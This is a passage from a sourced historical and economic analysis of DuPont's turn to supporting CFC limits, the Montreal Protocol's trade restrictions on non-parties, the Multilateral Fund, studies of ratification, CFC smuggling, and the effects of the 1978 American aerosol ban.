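Six months later DuPont was still resisting large reductions. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He also repeated the company's 1975 pledge to stop making CFCs if they proved a threat to health. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper attacking the company's conduct, quotes the letter at length.

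On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the only member of the panel from industry. He and Steed told the head of the Freon division that CFC production would have to end almost completely for the stratosphere to recover. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, senior managers took less than a week to accept the advice and announce that DuPont would stop making CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas described the aim as an orderly transition, complete by the turn of the century.

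DuPont did not yet know whether its main substitute was safe. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that HFC-134a still had to pass health and environmental tests, which the company expected to take at least five years. Steed was optimistic but said there were no guarantees. Partway through a recent two-year trial, DuPont had found that a promising solvent for the electronics industry was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

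The announcement also alarmed some of DuPont's allies. Its customers had lobbied beside the company for more than a decade, and they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs. They now worried about where they would get supplies to service it.

### How a limit could make substitutes profitable

The collapse of the American aerosol market had made CFC-11 and CFC-12 a poor business, leaving producers with spare capacity and flat prices. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban. The figure fits the fall in tonnage, since American output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 was about 159,000 tonnes lower in 1985 than in 1974, equal to 20% of world production in 1974. It cannot mean 20 percentage points of market share, because the American share of world CFC production fell by only about ten points between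 1974 and 1984. If the estimate refers to tonnage, it includes sales that American companies lost when shoppers turned away from aerosols before the federal ban. Most of the lost business disappeared rather than passing to European producers, who kept their own aerosol market.

Substitutes would bring higher margins than CFCs because they were harder to make. Each needed a complex process and an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer companies could compete. The large producers also planned to specialise in different compounds, which would limit competition further.

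When manufacturers stopped their research on CFC substitutes around 1981, they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Forte gave the same range in September 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) state that companies had projected prices five to ten times those of CFC-11 and CFC-12, but they do not date the projection. The higher range may refer to particular compounds.

At any of these prices, a customer who could still buy cheap CFCs had no reason to switch. A limit on CFCs raises their price until the substitute is competitive. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices to between 6 and 11 times their starting level, depending on the compound. If that was even roughly correct, a freeze alone would have created a market for many of the substitutes.

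Most equipment manufacturers could absorb the higher price of CFC substitutes. If a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18, or 3%. The manufacturer will not volunteer to pay this, but it can pass the cost on if its competitors face the same increase.

DuPont expected to sell a smaller volume of substitutes than it had of CFCs, since some users would recycle refrigerant or do without fluorocarbons. Whether it gained would depend on the price of the substitutes. If they sold at 40% of the old CFC volume, revenue would double at five times the CFC price but fall by a fifth at twice the price. Profits would rise by less than revenue because substitutes also cost more to make.

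Glas said that $3 billion of CFCs were sold worldwide and that 70% of this was about to be regulated out of existence, which created "a tremendous market potential". *Du Pont* quotes the remark without a date.

### Weighing the motives

Expected profit from substitutes does not by itself explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986. The company had fought EPA's earlier proposal to limit CFC production, even though it had a list of candidate substitutes in 1980, its margins on CFCs were already thin, and a limit would have helped create a market for them.

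The likelihood of purely American rules explains both decisions better. EPA's 1980 plan would have bound producers in the United States, and no treaty existed to bind anyone else, so European companies with idle factories stood to gain. Once that threat receded, DuPont had no need to support any limit. By 1986 EPA faced a court-ordered deadline for a decision on CFCs, and Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. By then governments had also concluded the Vienna Convention, under which they could agree on limits for all producers. DuPont's 1986 statement fits this explanation, since the company insisted that only cooperation among countries would be effective and wanted any further American rules to be consistent with international agreements.

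Rowlands also cites fear of lawsuits as a reason. In 1986 a draft EPA study forecast a large increase in skin cancer if CFC emissions continued unchecked, at a time when smokers' families and others were starting to sue tobacco companies. The fear was reasonable, but Rowlands infers its influence mainly from how American companies behaved in general, and there is little evidence that it swayed DuPont in particular.

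DuPont's concern for its reputation is easier to document. CFCs brought in only 2.2% of the company's revenue in 1986, according to figures Dugoua cites, so bad publicity about them could damage a far larger business. In March 1988 DuPont's vice-president for external affairs urged colleagues to announce a phase-out before other producers did, so that the company would get most of the credit.

DuPont said it followed the science. Heckert recalled that the company "didn't hesitate to act" once there was hard evidence, and another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. This may be true, but it proves little, because DuPont had worked out the commercial side two years earlier. Falkner points out that the panel's report did not require a phase-out. Most CFC users still regarded the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise,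 and DuPont could have said the same. In his view, the company saw where regulation was heading and moved early to help shape an orderly transition.

Even so, the science must have determined the timing in 1988. Heckert defended CFCs in a letter on 4 March, and DuPont was abandoning them by the end of the month. The market is not known to have changed in those weeks, but the Ozone Trends Panel had reported measured ozone losses, which Heckert had implied did not exist. The evidence for 1986 is weaker because Steed and McFarland's modelling, which gave managers a real reason to worry about growth, arrived together with the threat of regulation, and their effects are hard to separate.

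The expiry of CFC patents is a popular but unconvincing explanation for DuPont's support. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told *New Scientist* in 1990 that the industry supported the Protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs, but DuPont officials denied to Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had influenced them. The dates support the denial. American patents then lasted 17 years, so those on compounds invented around 1930 would have expired by about 1950, and competitors had been making the same gases for decades before the Protocol.

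### Did DuPont have a secret lead?

European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty so it could take over their export markets. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world output, but only at a level that left room for growth. Richard Benedick, the American negotiator, called the suspicion unfounded because DuPont had admitted stopping its research in 1981. ICI also held early patents on HFC-134a, so the Americans were probably not the only ones who knew which chemicals to pursue.

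Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested the idea by tracking 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts considered the best candidates for replacing CFCs. She counted the American patents that mentioned them, by application date, and the scientific articles that mentioned them in a large database of journals. Both counts were low and nearly flat until 1987, then rose steeply. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30 between 1987 and 1990.

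To allow for a general rise in chemical research, Dugoua compared the 14 substitutes with industrial air pollutants unrelated to the ozone layer. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from this comparison, an increase of almost 400% on the earlier average. Treating all the substitutes as one group gave an increase of only 135%. This lower figure is safer because about 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, and the first method counts those patents more than once. The corresponding increases for scientific articles were about 576% and 177%.

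Monthly patent applications climbed gradually, with no jump when governments signed the treaty, and most of DuPont's came after 1989. Companies that had been hiding finished inventions would likely have rushed to patent them right after the signing, before a competitor did. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied did apply for a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies, but these patents fell far short of a complete set of substitutes.

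Dugoua's study is better evidence that innovation followed the prospect of restrictions than that the Montreal Protocol alone caused it. The comparison does not separate the protocol's effect from everything else that affected these chemicals after 1987, including ratification, the 1990 and 1992 amendments and new American law. The rise in patents first becomes statistically significant in 1989, after the Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure was responsible by looking at six substitutes with only industrial uses. Patents on nearly all of these also rose sharply, which suggests that consumer pressure was not the main cause.

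The aerosol bans of the 1970s produced no comparable rise. Pumps and hydrocarbons could already replace CFCs in spray cans, so the bans gave companies little reason to work on these 14 chemicals, which were meant for foam, refrigeration and solvents.

Dugoua uses her results to answer the economist Scott Barrett's pessimistic model of environmental treaties, in which many countries join only when cutting pollution is cheap and they would have made most of the cuts anyway. Barrett assumes that the cost of cutting pollution is fixed. But if a modest, binding limit leads companies to do research, further cuts become cheaper, and governments can agree to limits they would earlier have rejected. Governments rejected a complete phase-out in 1987 but accepted one in 1990, partly because substitutes had become cheaper and partly because of new measurements of ozone loss.

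### What went against DuPont

DuPont revived its research in 1986 and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, according to Falkner. The market the company was preparing for was smaller than it had hoped.

Electronics companies were DuPont's biggest disappointment. They used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and selling it for this purpose was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner derived from natural materials could replace CFC-113. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, while chemical producers were still looking for a replacement to sell.

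In Europe, chemical producers offered HCFC-22 to companies that filled spray cans, but most chose hydrocarbons, as American companies had in the 1970s. Some refrigerator makers later switched to hydrocarbons too. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten trial models cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. They gained no share of the North American market, partly because of American safety rules. Large commercial cooling systems, a much bigger market, continued to use HCFCs and HFCs, so the chemical producers kept most of the refrigerant business.

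Congress also taxed away some of the profit that producers would have made from scarcity. When a government restricts CFCs, their price rises but production costs do not, and producers keep the difference. A tax takes part of that gain for the government while leaving customers a reason to switch. Maxwell and Briscoe place the CFC tax in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, but EPA dates it from January of that year, months before those amendments became law.

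The amendments limited HCFCs and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. It told Congress that refrigeration needed them in the near term and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. This was partly true, because companies hesitate to build factories for chemicals that governments may soon ban. But HCFCs still contain chlorine, and scientists had warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might prove unacceptable. ICI took the warning more seriously and concentrated on HFCs, which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases.

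By 1991 DuPont had accepted limits on the HCFCs that destroy the most ozone. That year its executives encouraged EPA's administrator to speed up the CFC phaseout, and President Bush later moved the American phaseout deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995. Maxwell and Briscoe count the earlier deadline among the measures that hurt DuPont, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the company had asked for a faster schedule.

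## How trade restrictions on non-parties worked

American producers accepted international limits partly because they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. But the Montreal Protocol binds only the states that join it. A state that stayed out could have kept making CFCs, sold them abroad and attracted the factories that other countries were closing. Article 4 of the Protocol therefore restricts trade between parties and non-parties. By 1997 only 24 states had still not joined, most of them newly formed or at war. It is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions contributed to this, because from 1990 the parties also offered developing countries money to comply.

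### The threshold for entry into force

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) contains the text that governments adopted in 1987. Under Article 16, the Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it, those states together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, and the Vienna Convention was in force. Otherwise, it would enter into force 90 days after the last condition was met. Ratification by the European Community would not count in addition to those of its member states.

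Eleven ratifications were easy to get, so the consumption requirement mattered more. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) puts 1986 consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, at 364,000 tonnes for the United States, 343,000 for the European Community, 135,000 for Japan and 129,000 for Russia. If the United States had stayed out, nearly every other large user would have had to ratify to meet the requirement. A government could therefore ratify early without fear that its own industry would face limits while most of its competitors did not.

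By the end of 1988, 29 states and the Community had ratified the Protocol, and it entered into force on the first possible day. States that joined later immediately had to meet the limits that already applied to the original parties, unless they qualified for the developing countries' grace period.

### What Article 4 restricted

Summaries often mix the 1987 text with a later amendment, which differs mainly on exports. The parties adopted the amendment in London in June 1990, and it entered into force on 10 August 1992, according to a United Nations handbook.

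| Trade with non-parties | 1987 text | After the London amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Banned within a year of entry into force | Banned from 1 January 1990 |
| Exports of CFCs and halons | Banned from 1993 for developing parties only | Banned from 1993 for all parties |
| Imports of products containing them | Banned after the parties agree a list | Same |
| Imports of products made with them | Parties to study whether a ban is feasible | Same |
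| Non-parties that comply | Parties may import from them | Parties may import from them and export to them |

The London amendment also extended the trade restrictions to the chemicals that the parties added that year, such as carbon tetrachloride. Under the current text in UNEP's *Article 4*, a state that has joined the Protocol but not accepted the limits on a particular chemical now counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

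Under the 1987 text, industrial countries could still export CFCs to non-parties, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract these exports when it calculated its consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes, used 80 at home and sold 20 to a non-party would have a consumption of 80 tonnes in 1992 and 100 in 1993. If its limit were 80, it would have to stop supplying the non-party or cut its own use by 20 tonnes. The OECD says the rule was meant to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join.

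This rule would have had little effect on most developing countries, since they were far enough below their limits to absorb the extra tonnes. That is probably why the 1987 text banned their exports to non-parties outright.

The Protocol needed a separate clause for finished products because it does not count CFCs inside a manufactured product as a controlled substance. Without this clause, a non-party could have filled refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to parties. EPA had closed a similar gap in 1978 when it banned imports of filled spray cans. The parties' list of restricted products took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. The list covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers,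 and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastic foam.

Products made with CFCs but not containing them were potentially a much larger category, ranging from circuit boards to flash-frozen food. In 1993 the parties' technical panel reported that inspectors could find traces of CFCs in some of these goods, but only at great expense. CFC solvents used on electronics left no detectable traces. The panel advised against restrictions, and the parties agreed at their meeting in Bangkok that year.

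Under Article 4, parties also had to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using CFCs. They could not give new subsidies, aid, credits or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce CFCs. Equipment for recycling CFCs or developing substitutes was exempt.

A non-party could escape the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the Protocol's limits and with Article 4, and if it had submitted data to prove this. Complying with Article 4 meant restricting its own trade with other non-parties. A developing country that was willing to control CFCs at all was better off inside the treaty, because parties with low consumption could delay the limits for ten years, while the exemption required non-parties to meet the main schedule without that delay.

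### Preventing leakage or drawing states in

The restrictions were meant to prevent leakage, in which production moves to non-parties and the goods come back as imports, and to discourage countries from staying out. Some negotiators later said the main purpose was to get as many countries as possible to join, while others regarded wide membership as a side effect of measures to keep industry from relocating.

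Trade restrictions meant to prevent leakage need a different design from those meant to deter states from staying out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that a measure against leakage has to match the pollution from making each traded product, which is hard to calculate when identical goods are made by different processes. A measure meant to deter states from staying out can be blunt because its purpose is coercion. The Protocol's bans on CFCs and on products containing them served both aims. The clause on products made with CFCs was useless against leakage once the panel found that customs officers could not enforce it, but until then it could still worry exporters.

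The United States had also threatened to restrict trade on its own. In early 1987, during the treaty talks, Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus introduced bills that would have cut American CFC use and restricted imports from countries without comparable controls. Congress did not pass them, but they gave European officials a concrete reason to fear that their exporters could lose access to the American market even if the negotiations failed. It is hard to judge how much this contributed to the agreement, because Britain and France also had domestic reasons to change their positions that summer.

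### Were the restrictions compatible with GATT?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which became part of the World Trade Organization's rules in 1995, generally forbids the trade bans that Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires. Article I of GATT requires a member to treat every other member's goods the same as like goods from anywhere else. A country that admits CFCs from a party to the Protocol but refuses them from a non-party treats like goods differently. Article XI of GATT also forbids most import and export bans.

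The defence would have rested on Article XX, which allows exceptions for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It also allows exceptions for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the country restricts its own production or consumption too. Under either exception, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail", or be a disguised restriction on trade.

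The OECD lists several points in the Protocol's favour: the ozone layer is plausibly an exhaustible resource, the controls rest on international scientific assessments, and many governments agreed that action was necessary. The exemption for compliant non-parties also helps, because it makes a country's treatment depend on its conduct and not only on its membership. An import ban by the United States alone would have lacked the support of an international agreement, so governments that disliked unilateral sanctions had some reason to prefer Article 4.

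A challenge might still have succeeded. In earlier cases, panels had refused to call a trade restriction necessary if the country could reasonably have used a measure less inconsistent with GATT. A developing non-party could also have complained that it had to meet the main schedule to keep trading, while a similar country inside the treaty had ten more years. A ban on products made with CFCs would have been the hardest to defend, because it would have treated identical circuit boards differently depending on whether the manufacturer had cleaned them with CFCs.

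Nobody tested these arguments. The OECD found no trade dispute, either between parties or with a non-party, over the Protocol's first eight years. As more countries joined, fewer had reason to complain about the restrictions.

### Why joining could become the cheaper choice

A country that cuts its CFC use pays the whole cost itself but shares the benefit with every other country, including those that do nothing. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, modeled this as a prisoners' dilemma with many players, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. He proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty. The limit depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

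Trade restrictions make the cost of staying out of a treaty depend on how many other countries have joined. In an invented example with 100 identical countries, complying costs each country $10 million a year, after subtracting its own benefit from the ozone it saves. A country outside the treaty loses $0.2 million a year in trade with each country inside.

| Other countries in the treaty | Cost of staying out ($ million) | Cost of joining ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
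|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 10 | Stay out |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | Stay out |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 60 | 12 | 10 | Join |
| 90 | 18 | 10 | Join |

The tipping point is 50 members. With fewer, countries stay out and existing members would save money by leaving. Once membership passes 50, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries, until all have joined. The same restrictions can therefore lead to no members or full membership, depending on how many countries belong at the start.

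Members also lose trade with every country outside. If that too costs them $0.2 million per country, the tipping point rises to 75. With 75 other countries inside and 24 outside, staying out costs a country $15 million and joining costs it $14.8 million.

An entry-into-force threshold helps countries get past the tipping point. If this imaginary treaty starts only when 80 countries have ratified it, the first to ratify have no obligations under it until there are enough members to make membership worthwhile. The Protocol's requirement that ratifying countries account for two-thirds of world consumption may have worked this way. When the trade restrictions began, they already covered most of the market.

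Real countries differ in how much they lose from trade restrictions. If joining costs $10 million, an exporter that loses $0.5 million for each member will join once more than 20 others have joined. A large country that trades little may lose only $0.05 million for each member, or less than $5 million even if all the others join, so it will never join because of trade restrictions alone. But if the others pay $7 million of its costs, it will join once there are more than 60 members.

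The restrictions work as a threat only if the parties would really impose them. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs that the United States put on steel in 2002, which the World Trade Organization found to be illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Parties to the Protocol had some reason to carry out their threat, since a ban on CFC imports protected their own producers from competition. An export ban was less attractive because it reduced those producers' sales.

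### Who joined before there was any money

By November 1989, seven months before the London meeting created a fund for developing countries, 49 states and the European Community had joined the Protocol. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office lists 13 states that had not signed it but acceded later. Nine of these were developing countries: Cameroon, Fiji, Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Singapore, Trinidad and Tobago, and Tunisia.

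Given these accessions, the OECD's statement that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting better describes the large countries that mattered most. The early accessions show that some developing countries did not need a fund to persuade them. Malaysia and Singapore exported electronics, so the threat to trade is a plausible reason they joined. But most of the nine used little CFC, so they gave up little by joining. They also received the ten-year grace period, and the 1987 text already contained a general promise to help arrange aid.

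South Korea provides better evidence. Its factories supplied 36% of the controlled chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on buying from parties was not a serious threat. Its exports were more vulnerable, because its electronics industry sold $13.5 billion of goods abroad in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. South Korea joined the Protocol in 1992.

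Korea is unlikely to have joined the Protocol for money from the fund, because early estimates of its costs were much higher than what it could expect to receive. For a time its consumption was also too high for it to count as a developing country under the Protocol. When it regained that status in 1994, it accepted a request from the parties not to draw on the fund.

Many of the electronics Korea exported were made with CFCs but did not contain them. In 1992 the parties had not yet decided whether to restrict such goods, and in 1993 they decided not to. Korea may therefore have joined partly to avoid a restriction that was never imposed. The OECD also gives other possible reasons, including public concern about the ozone layer, access to new technology, and signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning CFCs. An electronics exporter whose customers no longer wanted CFCs would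 have had to adapt even without Article 4.

Taiwan faced a similar threat but could not join, because the Protocol is open only to states and regional organisations such as the Community, and most governments did not recognise Taiwan as a state. It followed the Protocol's controls anyway, most likely because it depended on exports. The fund supported only parties, so it cannot have been the motive. As in Korea, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the legal threat from that of foreign customers' preferences.

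### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

China and India had nearly 40% of the world's people but used few CFCs. In 1986 China consumed 46,600 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone damage, and India consumed 2,390. Both expected far more of their people to buy refrigerators. India was planning to expand its CFC production and at first resisted joining the Protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. With such large domestic markets, both countries could have done without imported CFCs, and access to foreign markets mattered less to them than to Korea.

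The grace period alone did not persuade them to join, although it let a developing party consume up to 0.3 kg per person a year. At that level, the two countries together could have used close to 600,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States and Japan combined had used in 1986. Both countries said they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

The parties agreed in London in June 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of replacing the controlled chemicals. Industrial countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on the executive committee. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can spend the money without the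 other side's consent.

The parties set aside $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million for the accession of China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The budget then rose to $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. In 1997 the World Bank, one of four agencies that carry out the work, had $250 million of projects that it expected to eliminate over 50,000 tonnes of consumption, at a cost of about $5,000 a tonne. Projects run by the UN's development and industrial agencies cost between $7,000 and $8,000 a tonne.

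The Fund also gave the parties some leverage over countries that had already joined. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how Mauritania persistently failed to report its consumption until a committee recommended withdrawing the status that made it eligible for funding. Mauritania then submitted the data within days. But the offer of compensation also led some countries to quickly acquire capacity to make the chemicals so they could claim more money for closing it.

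The Fund was probably decisive for China and India, which had made money a condition of joining and joined after receiving it. The OECD argues that the trade restrictions also mattered, because the Fund brought in enough of the world to leave only a small market outside, and the restrictions then made joining the sensible choice for almost everyone else. This matches the invented example, but it cannot be confirmed from the record. Membership rose quickly after 1990, but the Fund, the tighter export ban, cheaper substitutes and new evidence of ozone loss all arrived within a few years of one another.

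China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The OECD says this helped persuade China to bring its phase-out forward by five years. But the parties' list of products subject to the trade restrictions took effect only in May 1992, when China was already a party. Foreign buyers had evidently begun to avoid CFC refrigerators without a legal ban.

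### Statistical studies of ratification

Economists have tried to separate these influences by comparing when countries ratified. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) treats ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of joining grows over time. Each ratification should speed up later ones if it makes joining more attractive, but delay them if governments prefer to benefit from other countries' efforts. Wagner uses ratification dates to estimate the direction and size of this effect for the Montreal Protocol and for two groups of trade and investment treaties.

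Comparing ratification dates is a direct test of the tipping-point idea, but the dates alone cannot show why one ratification encouraged another. As more countries joined, those outside lost more trade, but they also faced more diplomatic pressure, and the market for substitutes grew.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied the Protocol's amendments, which countries ratify separately. They used a World Bank database of regional trade agreements, 44 of which require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. Countries in such agreements ratified the amendments faster. Agreements without these clauses also raised the chance of ratification in a given year, but by less. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments ratified quickly to protect their gains from trade.

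The result supports the general claim that countries with more trade to lose join sooner. The study compares countries by their other trade agreements, so it does not measure the effect of Article 4 itself. The earliest of those agreements with an ozone clause took effect in 1994, after Korea, China and India had all joined. Countries that sign trade agreements may also be more willing to ratify treaties in general.

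The study also found that new trade agreements led countries to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their limits, usually without exceeding them. Clauses on the Protocol in these agreements offset much of this increase, and they worked about equally well whether or not members could enforce them through the agreement's dispute procedure. Lundberg and colleagues note that rigorous statistical work on the Protocol is scarce.

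### How often the parties used the restrictions

The ban on importing CFCs from non-parties applied automatically from January 1990, so the parties did not have to vote on each country. UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* lists eleven decisions from the parties' third to eighth meetings. Judging by their titles, these decisions concern lists of products, the feasibility study and the extension of the rules to other chemicals, and none targets a particular country.

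The exemption for compliant non-parties was used more. By the end of 1995, the committee reviewing applications had considered data from 22 states and accepted 13 of them, according to Victor. He thinks the threat of restrictions helps explain why so many countries joined. These cases suggest that governments took the threat seriously, since a state that expected no consequences would have had little reason to send its data.

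The restrictions were also meant to stop companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty, and the OECD reports very few documented cases of companies relocating to escape the controls. But once nearly every country had joined, there was almost nowhere outside the treaty to move to, so the lack of relocation is weak evidence of how well the bans would have worked against a large group of non-parties.

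By 1997 the 24 remaining non-parties had a combined population of about 120 million, and none was a significant producer or consumer. The restrictions still mattered for chemicals added later. Only 72 of the Protocol's 163 parties had accepted the 1992 Copenhagen amendment, so the other 91 counted as non-parties for trade in some of the chemicals it covered.

### Smuggling between parties

Article 4 did not address illegal trade among the parties, which became a serious problem in the 1990s. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year. That was small compared with the 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons that the United States had used in 1986, but large for chemicals that industrial countries were supposed to have almost stopped using. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that in some American ports only narcotics exceeded smuggled CFCs in value.

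Smuggling CFCs was profitable because demand outlasted legal supply. About 90% of American cars had air conditioning, and converting a system that ran on CFCs cost between $200 and $800. A garage could refill it with smuggled gas instead and make up to $2,000 on a canister. The American tax on CFCs reached $5.35 a pound by 1995 for the most damaging ones. It sped up the phase-out by helping to make substitutes competitive, but it also made evasion more profitable by widening the gap between legal and illegal prices.

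Smugglers could obtain CFCs because the Protocol still allowed some production. Developing countries did not yet face limits, and factories in industrial countries could supply them. Russia, which was struggling to comply, was another suspected source. Some traders brought CFCs into the United States with papers showing another destination, then never shipped the chemicals onward. Others labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal to trade. The false labels were difficult to disprove because new and recycled CFCs are the same chemical.

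In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. They also barred any party still producing a chemical after its phase-out date from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. But they rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. Although they had been willing to threaten non-parties with a loss of trade, they preferred to offer advice and financial help to members in difficulty. Russia, for example, restricted its own exports from July 1996, and the parties recommended international aid for its phase-out.

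DeSombre expected the black market to shrink on its own. Smuggled gas was often impure, and large companies would not risk putting it in expensive cooling equipment. The remaining demand came mainly from car air conditioners, which wear out within a few years, and new ones did not use CFCs. Illegal production lasted longer than this reasoning suggests. Lundberg and colleagues cite evidence published in 2019 that China had increased its production and use of CFC-11 in violation of its commitments, almost three decades after it joined the Montreal Protocol.

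## Whether the 1978 ban helped or hindered a global agreement

Participants and historians disagree about whether the 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans made the Montreal Protocol easier to reach. Some credit the United States with leading by example. Others think the ban persuaded Americans that the danger was over, and left their diplomats promoting a measure that required nothing more of their own country. The evidence suggests that the ban did more for the ozone layer than for the negotiations, where its effects were mixed and fairly small.

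### Early cuts and cheap propellants

The ban's clearest benefit was that less CFC reached the air. By the rough calculation from EPA's figures, annual emissions from American aerosols fell by about 275 million pounds, or 125,000 tonnes, after 1977. If emissions would have stayed at their 1977 level without the ban, it had prevented about 1.3 million tonnes by July 1989, when the Protocol's first limits took effect. That is nearly two years of world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at mid-1980s rates. The true figure is probably lower, because shoppers and manufacturers were already abandoning CFC sprays.

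The 1978 ban gave other governments no reason to sign a global agreement. If anything, a government has less reason to cut its own emissions when it expects another country to make cuts anyway.

The ban could also have helped by showing that substitutes were cheap. Rowlands cites an estimate that hydrocarbon propellants saved the American economy $165 million in 1983 alone. But this would have brought a treaty closer only if governments that opposed a ban had been unsure what substitutes cost and willing to learn from the American experience. There is little sign of either. One expert in the treaty talks even used such savings as an argument against a protocol. European governments could already see that Dutch fillers had almost stopped using CFCs. They worried more about their CFC producers, who would lose sales however well hydrocarbons worked.

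The cheap propellant that replaced CFCs in aerosols did not help replace them in refrigerators. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the aerosol market and the regulators moved so fast that DuPont had no time to commercialise a less damaging fluorocarbon propellant. The ban therefore did little to develop the kind of substitute that the Montreal limits would later require.

### American standing and the fear of acting alone

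Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued that his country's leadership was vital to a strong treaty. The ban could explain that leadership only if it made other governments take American proposals more seriously. Documents from 1987 show American influence but connect it with recent diplomacy. In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), Benedick reported that West Germany and Japan had asked whether the United States was changing its strong position. He noted that earlier high-level American approaches had led both countries to rethink their own policies. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Edward A. Parson, 1993) likewise dates American leadership to early 1986. By then the ban had been in force for seven years without changing Britain's or France's position.

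The 1978 ban did give the United States allies. Canada, Norway and Sweden had similar bans, and they helped the United States keep a proposal for binding limits under discussion when other governments saw no need for a protocol. But the Toronto Group did not require members to have a ban, since Switzerland joined without one, and the Nordic countries had started the treaty talks with their own draft.

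A more promising argument is that the ban gave American producers a reason to want equal limits on everyone. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise that these companies lost much of their aerosol business while European companies kept theirs. But the American producers opposed any further limits until 1986, when new American rules began to look likely, so the loss alone did not make them seek a treaty.

Richard Barnett, head of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, wrote in the *New York Times* that November that companies supported international action but would resist "premature, unilateral action" by American officials. He argued that controls in the United States alone would do little for the environment and could significantly harm the country's competitive position. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate politics, quotes the article.

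The government shared this concern. In June 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz warned Attorney General Edwin Meese that the worst outcome for American industry and consumers would be unilateral controls "added to our 1978 ban on CFCs for aerosol use". In the week before the signing, the United States demanded that the treaty take effect only after countries with about 90% of world CFC production had ratified it. According to a Los Angeles Times (1987) editorial, the administration said it wanted to protect American companies from competitors in countries that might stay out. Governments settled on a lower threshold.

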